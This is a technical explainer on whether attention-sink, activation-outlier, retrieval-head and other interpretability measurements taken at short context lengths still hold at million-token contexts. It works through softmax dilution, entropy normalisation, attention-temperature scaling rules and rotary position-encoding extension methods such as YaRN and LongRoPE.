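# Do interpretability and retrieval measurements made at moderate context lengths hold for very long contexts?

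## What is measured, and at what context lengths

A large language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts how the text continues. The context length, T, is the number of tokens in the input, and the context window is the largest context length the developer offers. Context windows have grown fast. Meta trained Llama-2, an open model it released in 2023, on sequences of 4,096 tokens. Kimi K3, an open model of 2.8 trillion parameters that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has a window of one million tokens, according to its launch post (Kimi, 2026).

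Researchers have developed diagnostics that use a model's internals or its answers to measure how it uses its context. They took most of these measurements at context lengths far below a million tokens. Whether the results hold at a million tokens depends partly on what the original experiments measured, which later authors do not always report accurately.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, typically of a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace a token's vector. It computes an update and adds it, which Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, write as

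$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

where $h_\ell$ is the output of layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is the update. The running sum is the residual stream. Its value for one token after one layer is a hidden state, each number in a hidden state is an activation, and the slot that a number occupies in the vector is its channel. The update comes from two components: a feed-forward network, which works on every token separately, and attention, which is the only place where information passes from one token to another.

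Attention runs in many heads in parallel. Each head has learned matrices that turn the hidden state of token t into a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. The dot product of a query with a key sets how much of the corresponding value goes into the head's output $o_t$:

$$A_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{j \le t} A_{t,j}\, v_j$$

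Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, and the normalisation on the left is the softmax. $A_{t,j}$ is the attention share of token j for that query. The shares are positive and add up to one, so a head's total attention is fixed and every added token takes part of it. The resulting fall in a token's share is called dilution.

Both sums stop at t because the causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token is therefore the only one that every query can attend to. For the same reason, appending text to an input doesn't change the earlier hidden states, as long as the model's position-encoding settings stay the same.

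### The diagnostics

Trained models tend to put a large attention share on the first token whatever it means. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, named such tokens attention sinks and traced them to the softmax: a head that finds no good match must still put its total somewhere. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, a preprint that presents a measurement suite called SinkProbe, turn this into a single number. Sink mass is the first token's attention share, averaged over the H heads, over the set G of layers that use softmax attention, and over every query except the first token's own:

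$$\sigma = \frac{1}{|G|\,H\,(T-1)} \sum_{\ell \in G} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{t=2}^{T} A^{(\ell,h)}_{t,1}$$

If a model spread its attention evenly, query t would divide its total among t tokens, so the average score over all queries would be (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T)/(T−1), or roughly (ln T)/T for large T. The paper's figure of about 1/T is right only for the last query. At 96 tokens the average is 0.044, while 1/T is 0.010, and at 768 tokens the average is about six times 1/T. Comparing a sink with 1/T therefore makes it look several times stronger, relative to even attention, than it is.

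Attention entropy, the average of −Σ A ln A over queries, heads and softmax layers, measures how spread out attention is, regardless of which positions receive it. It is near zero when one token receives almost all the attention, so it can also detect a sink on a token other than the first. Its maximum for a query over t tokens is ln t, which is 4.6 at 96 tokens and 13.8 at a million, so raw values from different lengths are hard to compare.

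Activation outliers, also called massive activations, are individual values in the residual stream that are far larger than the rest. Sun and colleagues count an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median of its hidden state. In Llama-2-7B, the largest was about 2,600, against a median of 0.2. Rizwan and colleagues instead take the largest absolute value at each layer and average it over layers. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the outliers to a single channel in the input of one feed-forward network.

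Retrieval heads are attention heads that copy facts out of the context. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, find them with a needle test, which plants a fact in irrelevant text at a chosen depth (its relative position, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end) and asks the model for it. A head hits a token in the planted fact when it gives that token its largest share of attention while the model is producing the same token. The head's retrieval score is the fraction of the fact's tokens that it hits. Wu and colleagues set the threshold for a retrieval head at an average score of 0.1, which about 3 to 6 percent of heads met. The score measures literal copying, and *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that it can miss heads that retrieve by meaning, as in paraphrase.

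Researchers also try to read the content of hidden states with other tools. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a property from hidden states, such as whether a statement is true. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and researchers hope that each direction has a meaning a person can name. A transcoder does much the same for the output of a feed-forward network. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) combines transcoders with activation patching, which replaces a component's activations with those from an altered prompt and measures how much the model's preference for the correct answer changes.

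The remaining diagnostics need only the model's answers. Recall by position is the probability of a correct answer at each depth of the evidence in the context. The recency gap is recall in the last quarter of the context minus recall in the first, so it is positive when the model recalls late evidence better. Benchmark scores are coarser still. RULER, for example, varies the number and type of planted facts and reports the share of correct answers, but does not record where the model attended.

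### The lengths behind the numbers

Rizwan and colleagues tabulated the longest context used in each of several lines of work. Three of their rows overstate the longest context at which the primary papers report a diagnostic measurement. The table below corrects those rows and adds two kinds of measurement that theirs omits.

| What was measured | Work | Length given in SinkProbe's table | Length of the measurement |
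|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the first tokens | Xiao and colleagues | 4M stream | Attention maps on 16-token sentences; caches of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens |
| Activation outliers | Sun and colleagues | 4K | 4,096 tokens |
| First-token share and outliers under gated attention | Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* | 128K | Test text, on models with a training length of 4,096; only RULER scores reach 128K |
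| Retrieval heads | Wu and colleagues | Not listed | 1K to 50K tokens |
| Circuits and transcoders | Draye and colleagues | Not listed | Models post-trained on sequences of 64 and 512 tokens |
| Sink mass, outliers, entropy, recency gap | Rizwan and colleagues | 1M | 96 to 768 tokens |
| Benchmark scores of Kimi K3 | Kimi | 1M | One score with a 1M window; no diagnostics |

The test in the streaming row did run over four million tokens, but each query attended to only a small fraction of them. StreamingLLM, the method Xiao and colleagues introduce, keeps the keys and values of the first four tokens and of a window of recent ones, and discards the rest. It numbers positions within this cache instead of within the original text. In the configurations they tabulate, the cache holds at most 4,096 tokens, and they state that the method does not extend the context length. The experiment shows that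 a model can run stably for a very long time if the sink tokens stay in the cache, but it does not measure how large the sink is when a query can attend to all four million tokens.

The gated-attention row combines two experiments on different models. Qiu and colleagues added a gate to the output of each attention head, a learned factor between 0 and 1 that can reduce the head's contribution to almost nothing. With the gate, the first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7 to 4.8 percent on language-modelling test data, in 15-billion-parameter models trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens. The 128K result comes from other models, which they trained further at 32K, extended to 128K with YaRN (a method that rescales how a model encodes positions), and scored on RULER. They don't report the first token's attention share for the extended models.

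The one-million-token entry for SinkProbe in its table is a planned measurement. Rizwan and colleagues fixed in advance seven lengths, from 4,000 to one million tokens, at which they intend to measure the released weights of Kimi K3. They state in the body of the preprint that the existing runs stop at 768 tokens. They also report that Kimi K3's technical report contains benchmark scores but none of these diagnostics. Their table also lists linear attention at one million tokens and long-context test suites at up to two million words, both without sink data.

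These corrections widen the gap considerably. Rizwan and colleagues count from 128K tokens, so they put a million-token window at eight times the range in which the diagnostics had been reported. The window is about 250 times as long as 4,096 tokens, which is both the longest context in the outlier measurements and the training length of the gated models. It is 20 times as long as the longest context measured for retrieval heads.

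### Four meanings of "long"

In the simplest sense, a context's length is its token count T, which determines how many tokens each softmax is computed over. By this measure, a context of a million tokens is long, unlike one of 768.

Context length can also be measured relative to the longest sequences used in training, which reverses the order. Rizwan and colleagues trained their small models at 96 tokens, so 768 is eight times the training length. Kimi K3 seems to have been trained on sequences of up to a million tokens. A set of third-party research notes on *Kimi K3* lists four training stages running from 8K to 1M, and codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* also gives a training context of a million. Qiu and colleagues extended their models' context after pretraining, so 128K is 32 times the pretraining length but only four times the length used in the extension.

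The sequence lengths used in training can affect a diagnostic at any test length. In experiments that varied those training lengths, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that the sink ratio, a related measure of how common sinks are, stayed stable as the maximum length changed but collapsed when training left out short contexts. Two models tested at the same T could therefore show very different sinks. Answer quality can also differ at the same T. Qiu and colleagues' ungated model scored 79.5 on RULER at 32K tokens before the YaRN step and 37.9 after it.

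Measurements also differ in how much of the context window they fill. Wu and colleagues' tests stop at 50K tokens, which is only a quarter of the window of one of their models, Yi-6B-200K. The fraction is less clear for Kimi K3. Its developer reports a score of 90.4 on BrowseComp, a test of web research, with a million-token window and no trimming of the context, but the launch post does not give the number of tokens the runs used. The usual set-up for that test compacts the context at 300K tokens, so presumably some of the untrimmed runs used more than that.

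The distance from the question to the evidence is another separate quantity. A fact at depth 0.9 of a million-token context lies about 100,000 tokens before a question at the end, as far away as a fact at the start of a 100,000-token context. The million-token context, however, has ten times as many competing tokens. A test that places its evidence near the end can therefore provide little information about long distances, even when T is very large.

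### Three strengths of generalisation

"The finding holds at a million tokens" can mean three things, which differ in strength. Judging such a claim requires knowing which of them the evidence supports and which kind of length the experiment increased.

A measurement may give the same value at much longer contexts. For example, an outlier of about 2,600 at 4,096 tokens might still be about 2,600 at a million. This is easy to check, but it is also easy to read too much into, because an average can stay the same while the values that make it up change. Rizwan and colleagues note that a recency gap near zero fits both a model that uses its whole context evenly and one whose preference reverses partway through the context.

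A measured value may change with context length but follow the same law throughout, so that a curve fitted at short lengths predicts the value at long ones. Sink mass may behave this way, since dilution lowers it as the context length T grows. In SinkProbe's ungated softmax models, it fell by about 24 percent with each of the first two doublings of T, from 96 to 384 tokens, and by 31 percent with the third, to 768. The larger third drop could be noise or the start of a departure from the law, and three random seeds, whose sink masses at 96 tokens ranged from 0.089 to 0.455, are not enough to tell which.

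The same mechanism may also still produce the behaviour at longer contexts, even if the measured value changes. Showing this requires an intervention at the longer length, in which researchers disable the component and check whether the behaviour disappears. Wu and colleagues came closest. They found largely the same retrieval heads in base models and in versions with extended windows, and disabling those heads reduced needle-test performance far more than disabling random ones. Their detection runs ended at 50K tokens, so the evidence that the same heads do the copying also ends near that length. Diagnostics that usually change together can't replace an intervention, because they don't always do so. When Qiu and colleagues placed their gate on the values instead of on the head's output, the average largest activation fell from 1,053 to 125, but the first token still received 29.7 percent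 of the attention.

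## What changes inside a transformer when the input grows

### What cannot change

The causal mask keeps the hidden states at the first 4,000 positions the same whether the model reads 4,000 tokens or a million. In every layer, the mask sets each position's attention scores for later tokens to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of exactly zero. Adding tokens after position 4,000 therefore doesn't change the attention weights, outliers or probe readings at the first 4,000 positions.

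A measurement at 4,000 tokens is thus exact for the first 4,000 positions of any longer input that begins with the same text, but it contains no information about later positions. An average over all positions, such as sink mass, mixes the two groups. In a million-token input, the first 4,000 queries make up only 0.4 percent of the queries averaged, and the short run included none of the rest. An average also understates how different the new queries are. If the first halves of Rizwan and colleagues' 768-token inputs behaved like their 384-token inputs, the 31 percent drop in sink mass means that the added queries gave the first token only about 38 percent as much attention as the earlier ones did.

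Some methods for extending a context window break the rule because they choose the scale of the position encoding from the total length of the input, which alters queries and keys at every position. Such a change can hurt performance even on short contexts, as Nakanishi (2025) found in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* after raising one position-encoding constant from 10,000 to 500,000 in an ordinary softmax model without retraining it. Sparse-attention schemes also break the rule if they decide which tokens to keep by comparing scores over the whole input. Some mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward networks, break it too if each network accepts a limited number of tokens and later tokens can displace earlier ones. Rounding is a smaller exception, because floating-point sums depend on the order of the additions and software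 may split the same sum differently for a longer input. The differences usually affect only the last digits, but one could occasionally change a close routing decision.

### Dilution, worked through

Later positions have more tokens in their softmax, and that alone can change their attention. Take one query, and suppose the evidence has score $s^*$ while each of the other T−1 tokens has score s, where a score is the scaled dot product $q \cdot k/\sqrt{d_k}$. With a margin $\Delta = s^* - s$, the evidence's attention share is

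$$a = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + (T-1)\,e^{s}} = \frac{1}{1 + (T-1)\,e^{-\Delta}}$$

For a margin of 12, the formula gives these values:

| Context length T | Evidence's share | Margin needed for a share of one half | Attention entropy | Entropy divided by ln T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 98% | 8.3 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| 131,072 | 55% | 11.8 | 5.9 | 0.50 |
| 1,048,576 | 13% | 13.9 | 12.4 | 0.89 |

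The turning point is at $e^{12}$, or about 163,000 background tokens. Well below that length, doubling the context from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowers the share by only about two percentage points, whereas well above it each doubling nearly halves the share. The formula therefore predicts a flat curve at short lengths even for a head that will later lose most of its attention to the evidence.

When a is one half, Δ = ln(T−1). Any other fixed share only adds a constant, ln(a/(1−a)), so whatever fixed share the head keeps, the margin must rise by ln 256, or about 5.5, as the context grows from 4,096 to 1,048,576 tokens. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reaches the same ln T requirement for background scores that vary from token to token.

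Real background scores vary, and the denominator sums $e^{s_j}$ over all of them. If the million background tokens in the example each scored 5 lower, their total weight would equal that of about 7,000 of the original ones, and the evidence would keep 96 percent of the attention. But a single extra token with the same score as the evidence would keep the evidence's share below one half at any length. This may be why Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, found that measured attention on the evidence predicted small models' errors much better than length did.

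### Entropy and its maximum

Attention entropy measures the same spreading across all tokens at once. If a query's attention entropy is H, roughly $e^{H}$ tokens share its attention. In the example, $e^{H}$ rises from 1.4 at a context length of 4,096 tokens to about 240,000 at 1,048,576.

A query's attention entropy is at most ln t, where t is the number of visible tokens. Dividing the entropy by this maximum makes different lengths comparable, because perfectly even attention then scores 1 at any length.

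Each query's entropy has to be divided by the log of the number of tokens that query can see before averaging over queries, because early queries see few tokens. If attention is perfectly even over a context of T tokens, the average raw entropy is about ln T − 1. Dividing that average by ln T gives 0.88 at 4,096 tokens and 0.93 at 1,048,576, which looks like a slight loss of focus even though attention is perfectly even at both lengths.

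Normalised entropy can mislead in the other direction. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the last 100 tokens has a raw entropy of 4.6 at any context length, but its normalised entropy falls from 0.55 to 0.33 between the same two lengths. Someone who saw only the normalised figure would conclude that the head had become more selective, so a report on entropy should give both the raw and normalised figures.

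### What the dispersion theorems assume

The example fixes the margin at 12 and lets T grow. Theorems on softmax dispersion generalise this: they assume that scores stay within some fixed range and show that no token can then keep its share. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, write δ for the spread, the highest possible score minus the lowest. Every one of the T shares then satisfies

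$$\frac{e^{-\delta}}{T} \le a \le \frac{e^{\delta}}{T}$$

so each falls in proportion to 1/T. Entropy follows suit. *LM-Infinite* (2023) proves that it is at least ln T − 2B when all scores lie between −B and B, and Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, prove that its normalised value tends to 1.

Veličković and colleagues also show why a transformer's attention scores should have a fixed range. A finite vocabulary gives a bounded set of input vectors. Continuous feed-forward layers map a bounded set to a bounded set, and attention outputs are weighted averages of value vectors, so they can't be larger than the largest value vector. Queries and keys, and the scores computed from them, therefore stay bounded at every layer, however long the input is. Rotary position encodings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends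 on position, do not remove this bound, because rotating a vector doesn't change its length. *Causal Optimal-Transport Attention* (2026) makes that argument explicitly.

Liu credits Chiang and Cholak's *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022), among others, with proving that dispersion limits sharp retrieval. Veličković and colleagues, however, say they gave the first rigorous proof of dispersion, and mention the 2022 paper for its remedy of multiplying scores by log n.

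The theorems hold in the limit and do not on their own give the length at which a particular model fails, which depends on the spread δ. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, Veličković and colleagues measured spreads from 2.28 to 14.78 across the heads of Gemma 2B, with an average of 5.69, and up to 32.74 in Gemma 7B (both open Google models). If those figures describe the scores that enter the softmax, a head with the average spread cannot give any token more than about 7 percent of its attention at 4,000 tokens, or 0.03 percent at a million. The head with a spread of 14.78 could still give one token 71 percent at a million, and the bound places practically no limit on a head with a spread of 32.74. Spreads may also widen on longer inputs, because more tokens give more chances of an extreme score.

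A model trained on longer inputs could also learn larger margins. Veličković and colleagues show that this requires larger weights in the query and key matrices, which they argue encourages overfitting. *Why Do Accumulated Transformations Extrapolate?* (2026) proves a related result, but describes its fixed bound on scores as an abstraction rather than a theorem about all trained transformers.

The assumption fails when the score includes an unbounded penalty for distance. *Causal Optimal-Transport Attention* works through the case where all content scores are equal and a token d positions back has c ln(1+d) subtracted from its score. The softmax denominator is then the sum of $k^{-c}$ for k from 1 to t. For c above 1 this sum converges, so nearby tokens keep a fixed share of the attention at any length. However, a distant fact then needs a content-score margin that grows with its distance.

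In a small experiment, Veličković and colleagues trained a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The head was right 98.6 percent of the time at 16 items, 53.8 percent at 1,024 and 12.4 percent at 16,384. They then sharpened each softmax by an amount that depended on its entropy, without retraining. Accuracy rose to 57.7 percent at 1,024 items but only to 14.0 percent at 16,384. They describe this method, called adaptive temperature, as ad hoc and say their theorem still applies to it.

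### Random competitors and the rules for rescaling

If background scores are random, the strongest competitor grows much more slowly than all the competitors combined. Suppose the scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Up to slowly varying factors, the expected number of T draws that exceed the mean by at least x is $T e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}$. This falls to one at x = σ√(2 ln T), which is about 4.1σ at 4,096 tokens and 5.3σ at 1,048,576. The evidence's score therefore has to be only about 1.2σ higher to outrank every competitor at the longer length.

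However, the evidence can outscore every competitor and still receive a small share of the attention, because the softmax divides by a sum over all the tokens. For a moderate σ, that sum is close to $T e^{\sigma^2/2}$ times the term for a token of average score, so the evidence must score ln T + σ²/2 above the average to receive half the attention. With σ = 1 and a million tokens, it needs a margin of 14.4, while the strongest competitor scores about 5.3 above the average. Liu cites a model by Ghaffari and colleagues in which the evidence's margin has to grow only as √(ln T). That rule applies to the share if σ is above about √(2 ln T), because the few highest scores then dominate the sum.

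The same distinction explains why researchers disagree about how to correct dilution. The usual correction multiplies every score by an inverse temperature β that grows with the context length T. In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) assume that every pair of tokens has the same similarity ρ, so the gap between the best match and the rest does not depend on T. They derive β ∝ ln T. If β = γ ln T, the critical value of γ is 1/(1−ρ). Below this value, attention spreads evenly and the layer pulls all tokens towards one direction, while above it each token attends only to itself.

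For independent normal scores, Chen and colleagues obtain √(ln T) instead, because the gap between the strongest score and the average widens as T grows. In *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026) place keys at random on a sphere in d dimensions. They find that the nearest keys get closer to the query as T grows, and that telling them apart requires β ∝ $T^{2/(d-1)}$. They attribute the different laws to different geometries of the competing scores.

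The next table sets β to 1 at 4,096 tokens and applies each rule at 1,048,576. The last column uses the earlier example, where the margin stays at 12, and only the ln T rule assumes a constant margin. Chen and colleagues classify the YaRN method as (ln T)², a rule that doesn't follow from any of these models.

| Growth of β | Assumption about scores | β at 1,048,576 tokens | Evidence's share in the example |
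|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 13% |
| √(ln T) | Independent normal scores | 1.29 | 84% |
| ln T | Constant gaps | 1.67 | 99.8% |
| (ln T)² | Not derived here | 2.78 | Over 99.9% |
| $T^{2/(d-1)}$, d = 128 | Keys spread over a sphere | 1.09 | 32% |
| $T^{2/(d-1)}$, d = 5 | Keys spread over a sphere | 16 | Over 99.9% |

When a head's keys have 128 dimensions, a common size, the power law requires the smallest change in the table, even less than a logarithm does. If the keys occupy a surface of lower dimension, that lower dimension sets the exponent.

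Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, replace these assumptions with a count, N(g), of the tokens whose scores for a given query lie within g of the highest. The critical β is the largest value of ln N(g)/g over all gaps g. The softmax cannot separate the top scores when β is well below this value, and it gives one token nearly all the weight when β is well above it. In the worked example, every competitor scores 12 below the evidence, so the critical value is ln T/12. It passes 1, the β of an ordinary softmax, at about 163,000 tokens, the same turning point as before.

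Hayase and Karakida's tests on trained models favored different powers of ln T. They first tried a range of powers on Qwen-7B-Chat, an open model with a training length of 8,192 tokens, using longer books and mathematical texts. The model predicted the text best with powers of 2 to 2.5. They then trained a 124-million-parameter model at 1,024 tokens, with a separate learned β for each position, and the learned values fitted a power of 0.4 to 0.5. Nakanishi had used the same kind of experiment to justify ln T, but fitted a logarithm plus a constant, which Hayase and Karakida left out. Over such a short range, a logarithm plus a constant can look much like a smaller power of ln T, so the two fits conflict less than they seem to.

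A single β may not suit the whole model. Vasylenko and colleagues learned the scaling separately for each head of a 120-million-parameter model and found that the heads differed strongly and that a plain logarithm fitted many of them poorly.

### The corrections and how far they have been tested

The critical-scaling theory has the least empirical support. Chen and colleagues checked it on simulated vectors passed through a single attention layer, not on a trained language model.

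Scalable-Softmax, Nakanishi's method, multiplies each score by s ln n, where n is the number of tokens the query can attend to and s is learned separately for each head. If the highest score exceeds the second highest by more than 1/s, its share of attention tends to 1 as n grows. If all scores lie within 1/s of one another, every share tends to zero. Because n counts only the tokens visible to the query, the computation at early positions still does not change when text is appended. It would change if an implementation used the total length instead.

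Nakanishi trained models of 162 million parameters on sequences of 1,024 tokens and measured their loss at lengths up to 20,000. With Scalable-Softmax, the loss stayed low to about ten times the training length, and the model retrieved planted facts reasonably well over a similar range. The standard softmax model's loss rose noticeably. These tests used the altered position-encoding constant that harmed the softmax model even at short lengths, so some of Scalable-Softmax's advantage comes from tolerating that change rather than resisting dilution. Switching a model to Scalable-Softmax after training hurt its performance on short contexts, but switching for the last eighth of pretraining gave results close to using it throughout. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) found that Scalable-Softmax improved retrieval of a planted passkey with almost every position encoding it compared.

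Anson, Wang and Aitchison (2025), in *Scale-invariant attention*, object that a logarithmic factor treats near and far tokens alike. It keeps attention concentrated, but the last 100 tokens still lose out to a growing crowd of distant ones. They want the ranges 10–100, 100–1,000 and 1,000–10,000 tokens back to receive similar total attention. Assuming normally distributed scores, they change the score S of a token d positions back to

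$$\sqrt{1 + 2\ln(1 + d/\tau)}\; S - 2\ln(1 + d/\tau)$$

where τ sets the size of the nearby region that stays almost unscaled; 10 tokens worked best. The expected weight before normalisation then falls as 1/(1 + d/τ). By that formula, the last 100 tokens would receive about 40 percent of the total expected weight at 4,096 tokens and 21 percent at 1,048,576. Under even attention their share would fall from 2.4 percent to 0.01 percent. In a model of 162 million parameters, the method generalised to at least 16 times the training length as measured by loss, and it matched the best alternatives on a needle test.

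Sparse alternatives to softmax attack the sum in the denominator. Vasylenko and colleagues use α-entmax, which gives a token with score z the share

$$\left[(\alpha-1)z - \tau\right]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

Here τ is a threshold chosen so that the shares add up to one, and the plus sign means that negative values become zero. A new token below the threshold gets a share of zero and leaves the other shares unchanged, which is impossible with softmax. If only m tokens clear the threshold, entropy cannot exceed ln m, however long the input. With a fixed temperature, however, the head may discard too much as T grows, because the range of random scores widens. The full method, ASEntmax, therefore learns a scaling δ + β(ln n)^γ, in which β and γ depend on the content.

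After training on sequences of 64 tokens, ASEntmax scored 95.3 percent on an associative-recall task at 65,000 tokens. That is a thousand times the training length, but only a sixteenth of a million-token window, and the task is synthetic. In language modelling, Vasylenko and colleagues report that ASEntmax is better than softmax at text prediction and retrieval at eight times the training length. Its sparsity removes only the tokens that score poorly, so text that resembles the evidence can still pass the threshold and draw attention away from it at any length.

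## How context windows are extended to a million tokens

Developers rarely train a model on million-token sequences from the start, because the computation required for full attention grows with the square of the length. They usually train on sequences of a few thousand tokens first, then change how the model encodes positions, or which earlier tokens each query can attend to, and train for a shorter time on longer text. A measurement made before these changes is therefore made on a different model from the one that reads a million tokens.

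A model's position encoding can change between two inputs even when its weights stay the same. Alibaba's model card for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (2024) gives default settings for 32,768 tokens and recommends switching on YaRN, which rescales the position encoding, for inputs of up to 131,072. It advises against leaving YaRN on otherwise, because some serving software then applies the same rescaling to short inputs, which can make the answers worse. Comparing the default model at 16K with the YaRN version at 128K therefore changes both the input length and the position encoding. The million-token version, Qwen2.5-1M, also differs in how it computes attention. *The Sparse Frontier* (Nawrot, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the models that run with a sparse attention method, which skips most query–key comparisons.

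### Rotary position encoding

Most open models encode position with a method that Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *RoFormer*. Rotary encoding splits the d entries of each query and key into d/2 pairs and treats each pair as a point in a plane. For a token at position t, it rotates pair i by the angle tθ_i, where

$$\theta_i = b^{-2i/d}, \qquad i = 0, \dots, d/2 - 1$$

and b is a constant called the base. Rotating both vectors leaves a dot product that depends on position only through the distance m = t − j:

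$$q_t \cdot k_j = \sum_{i=0}^{d/2-1} |q_t^{(i)}|\,|k_j^{(i)}|\,\cos(m\theta_i + \phi_i)$$

Here $|q_t^{(i)}|$ and $|k_j^{(i)}|$ are the lengths of pair i in the query and the key, and φ_i is the angle between them before rotation. The content of the two tokens determines the lengths and φ_i, and the distance between the tokens adds mθ_i to the angle.

Llama-2 uses attention heads 128 entries wide, or 64 pairs, with a base of 10,000. Pair 0 turns by one radian per token, so it completes a turn about every six tokens. Pair i completes a turn every 2π · 10,000^(i/64) tokens, which is 4,080 for pair 45 and 4,712 for pair 46. The 18 pairs from 46 to 63 therefore never complete a turn within 4,096 tokens. The slowest takes about 54,000 tokens to complete a turn and covers only 27 degrees in 4,096.

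Longer distances turn these 18 pairs to angles that never occurred in training. If a query and a key match perfectly in the slowest pair, so that φ is zero, the pair still contributes 89 percent of its maximum to the score at a distance of 4,096 tokens. At about 13,600 tokens it contributes nothing, and at 27,200 it subtracts that maximum, so a perfect match is scored as a perfect mismatch. Over a million tokens the slowest pair turns 19 times. The 46 faster pairs went through every angle in training, but not in the combinations that long distances produce.

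### Rescaling the angles

Position interpolation removes the unfamiliar angles by dividing every position by the extension factor s. Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Positional Interpolation*, used it to extend LLaMA models from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens with about a thousand steps of further training. For the same content, two tokens m positions apart get the attention score that the original model gave at distance m/s. Long-range scores therefore stay within the trained range, but nearby positions become harder to distinguish. Extending a model from 4,096 to 1,048,576 tokens requires s = 256, which reduces the angle between adjacent tokens from 57 degrees to 0.22 in the fastest-rotating pair of dimensions. An attention head that finds the previous token by its angle can no longer distinguish it from hundreds of others.

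YaRN, by Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), adjusts each pair according to how fast it turns. For Llama models, it leaves a pair unchanged if the pair turns more than 32 times within the original training length, slows it by the full factor s if it turns less than once, and blends the two rules in between. In the worked example, it leaves 21 pairs unchanged, blends the rules for 25 and slows the remaining 18 by the full factor. Leaving the fast pairs unchanged keeps neighbouring tokens distinct, and slowing the slow pairs keeps them within the angles they covered in training.

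YaRN also multiplies every attention score by (0.1 ln s + 1)², which produces the (ln T)² growth that Chen and colleagues attribute to YaRN. For s = 256 the multiplier is 2.4. It usually depends on the chosen window rather than the input, so it also sharpens attention at 4,096 tokens. If a head gives half its attention to the first token of a 4,096-token input and spreads the rest evenly, multiplying its scores by 2.4 raises the first token's share above 99.99 percent. In real heads the other tokens' scores vary more, and further training can undo part of the effect, but sink and entropy measurements can still change substantially at the same context length.

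*LongRoPE* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces YaRN's fixed rule with a search for a separate scaling factor for each pair of dimensions, and leaves the positions of the first few tokens unscaled. The search selects the factors that give the best text prediction, so their effect on short- and long-range scores differs from model to model. Ding and colleagues trained at up to 256K tokens, then rescaled the positions again to reach a window of 2,048K, eight times their longest training length. They also searched for separate factors for short inputs, to recover the performance lost through stretching. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini-128k, which uses the method, has one list of factors for inputs of up to 4,096 tokens and another for longer ones, so measurements at 4,000 and 5,000 tokens use different position encodings.

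Other developers raise the base and continue training. Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023) raised it from 10,000 to 1,000,000 for *Code Llama* and trained on sequences of 16,384 tokens. A larger base leaves pair 0 unchanged and slows each later pair more than the one before. Nakanishi's change from 10,000 to 500,000 slows pair 32 by a factor of 7 and the slowest pair by a factor of 47. A content match in the slow pairs then persists over longer distances, while the nearest tokens remain easy to tell apart. The middle pairs also slow, so scores change at distances of tens or hundreds of tokens too.

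The following table shows each method applied to the worked example at distances of up to 1,048,576 tokens. A base of 2.8 million slows the slowest pair by a factor of exactly 256.

| Method | Fastest pair, degrees per token | Pair 32, tokens per turn | Slowest pair, tokens per turn | Slow pairs that reach untrained angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 10,000, unchanged | 57 | 628 | 54,000 | 18 of 18 |
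| Position interpolation | 0.22 | 161,000 | 13.9 million | None |
| YaRN | 57 | 3,500 | 13.9 million | None |
| Base 500,000 | 57 | 4,400 | 2.6 million | 18 of 18 |
| Base 2.8 million | 57 | 10,500 | 13.9 million | 17 of 18 |

Changing the base of the rotary position embedding produces angles the model was not trained on, so developers also train the model on longer text. Because this training changes the weights too, a new measurement is needed to determine whether a diagnostic from the original model still applies.

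### Long distances are rare in training data

Training on sequences of a given length exposes a model to more pairs of tokens at short distances than at long ones. A sequence of L tokens contains L − m pairs at distance m. Even if a single document fills the sequence, three quarters of all pairs are at most half the sequence length apart, and only one in 16 is more than three quarters of the length apart.

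Real documents make the imbalance between short and long token distances worse. An, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, counted the distances between tokens in the SlimPajama training set at a training length of 2,048 tokens. Distances of up to 1,024 made up more than 80 percent, and distances of 1,536 or more made up less than 5 percent. They also pretrained small models at two training lengths and tracked how far back each could retrieve planted facts. Models that had seen a distance similarly often could retrieve facts from similarly far back, even when their training lengths differed.

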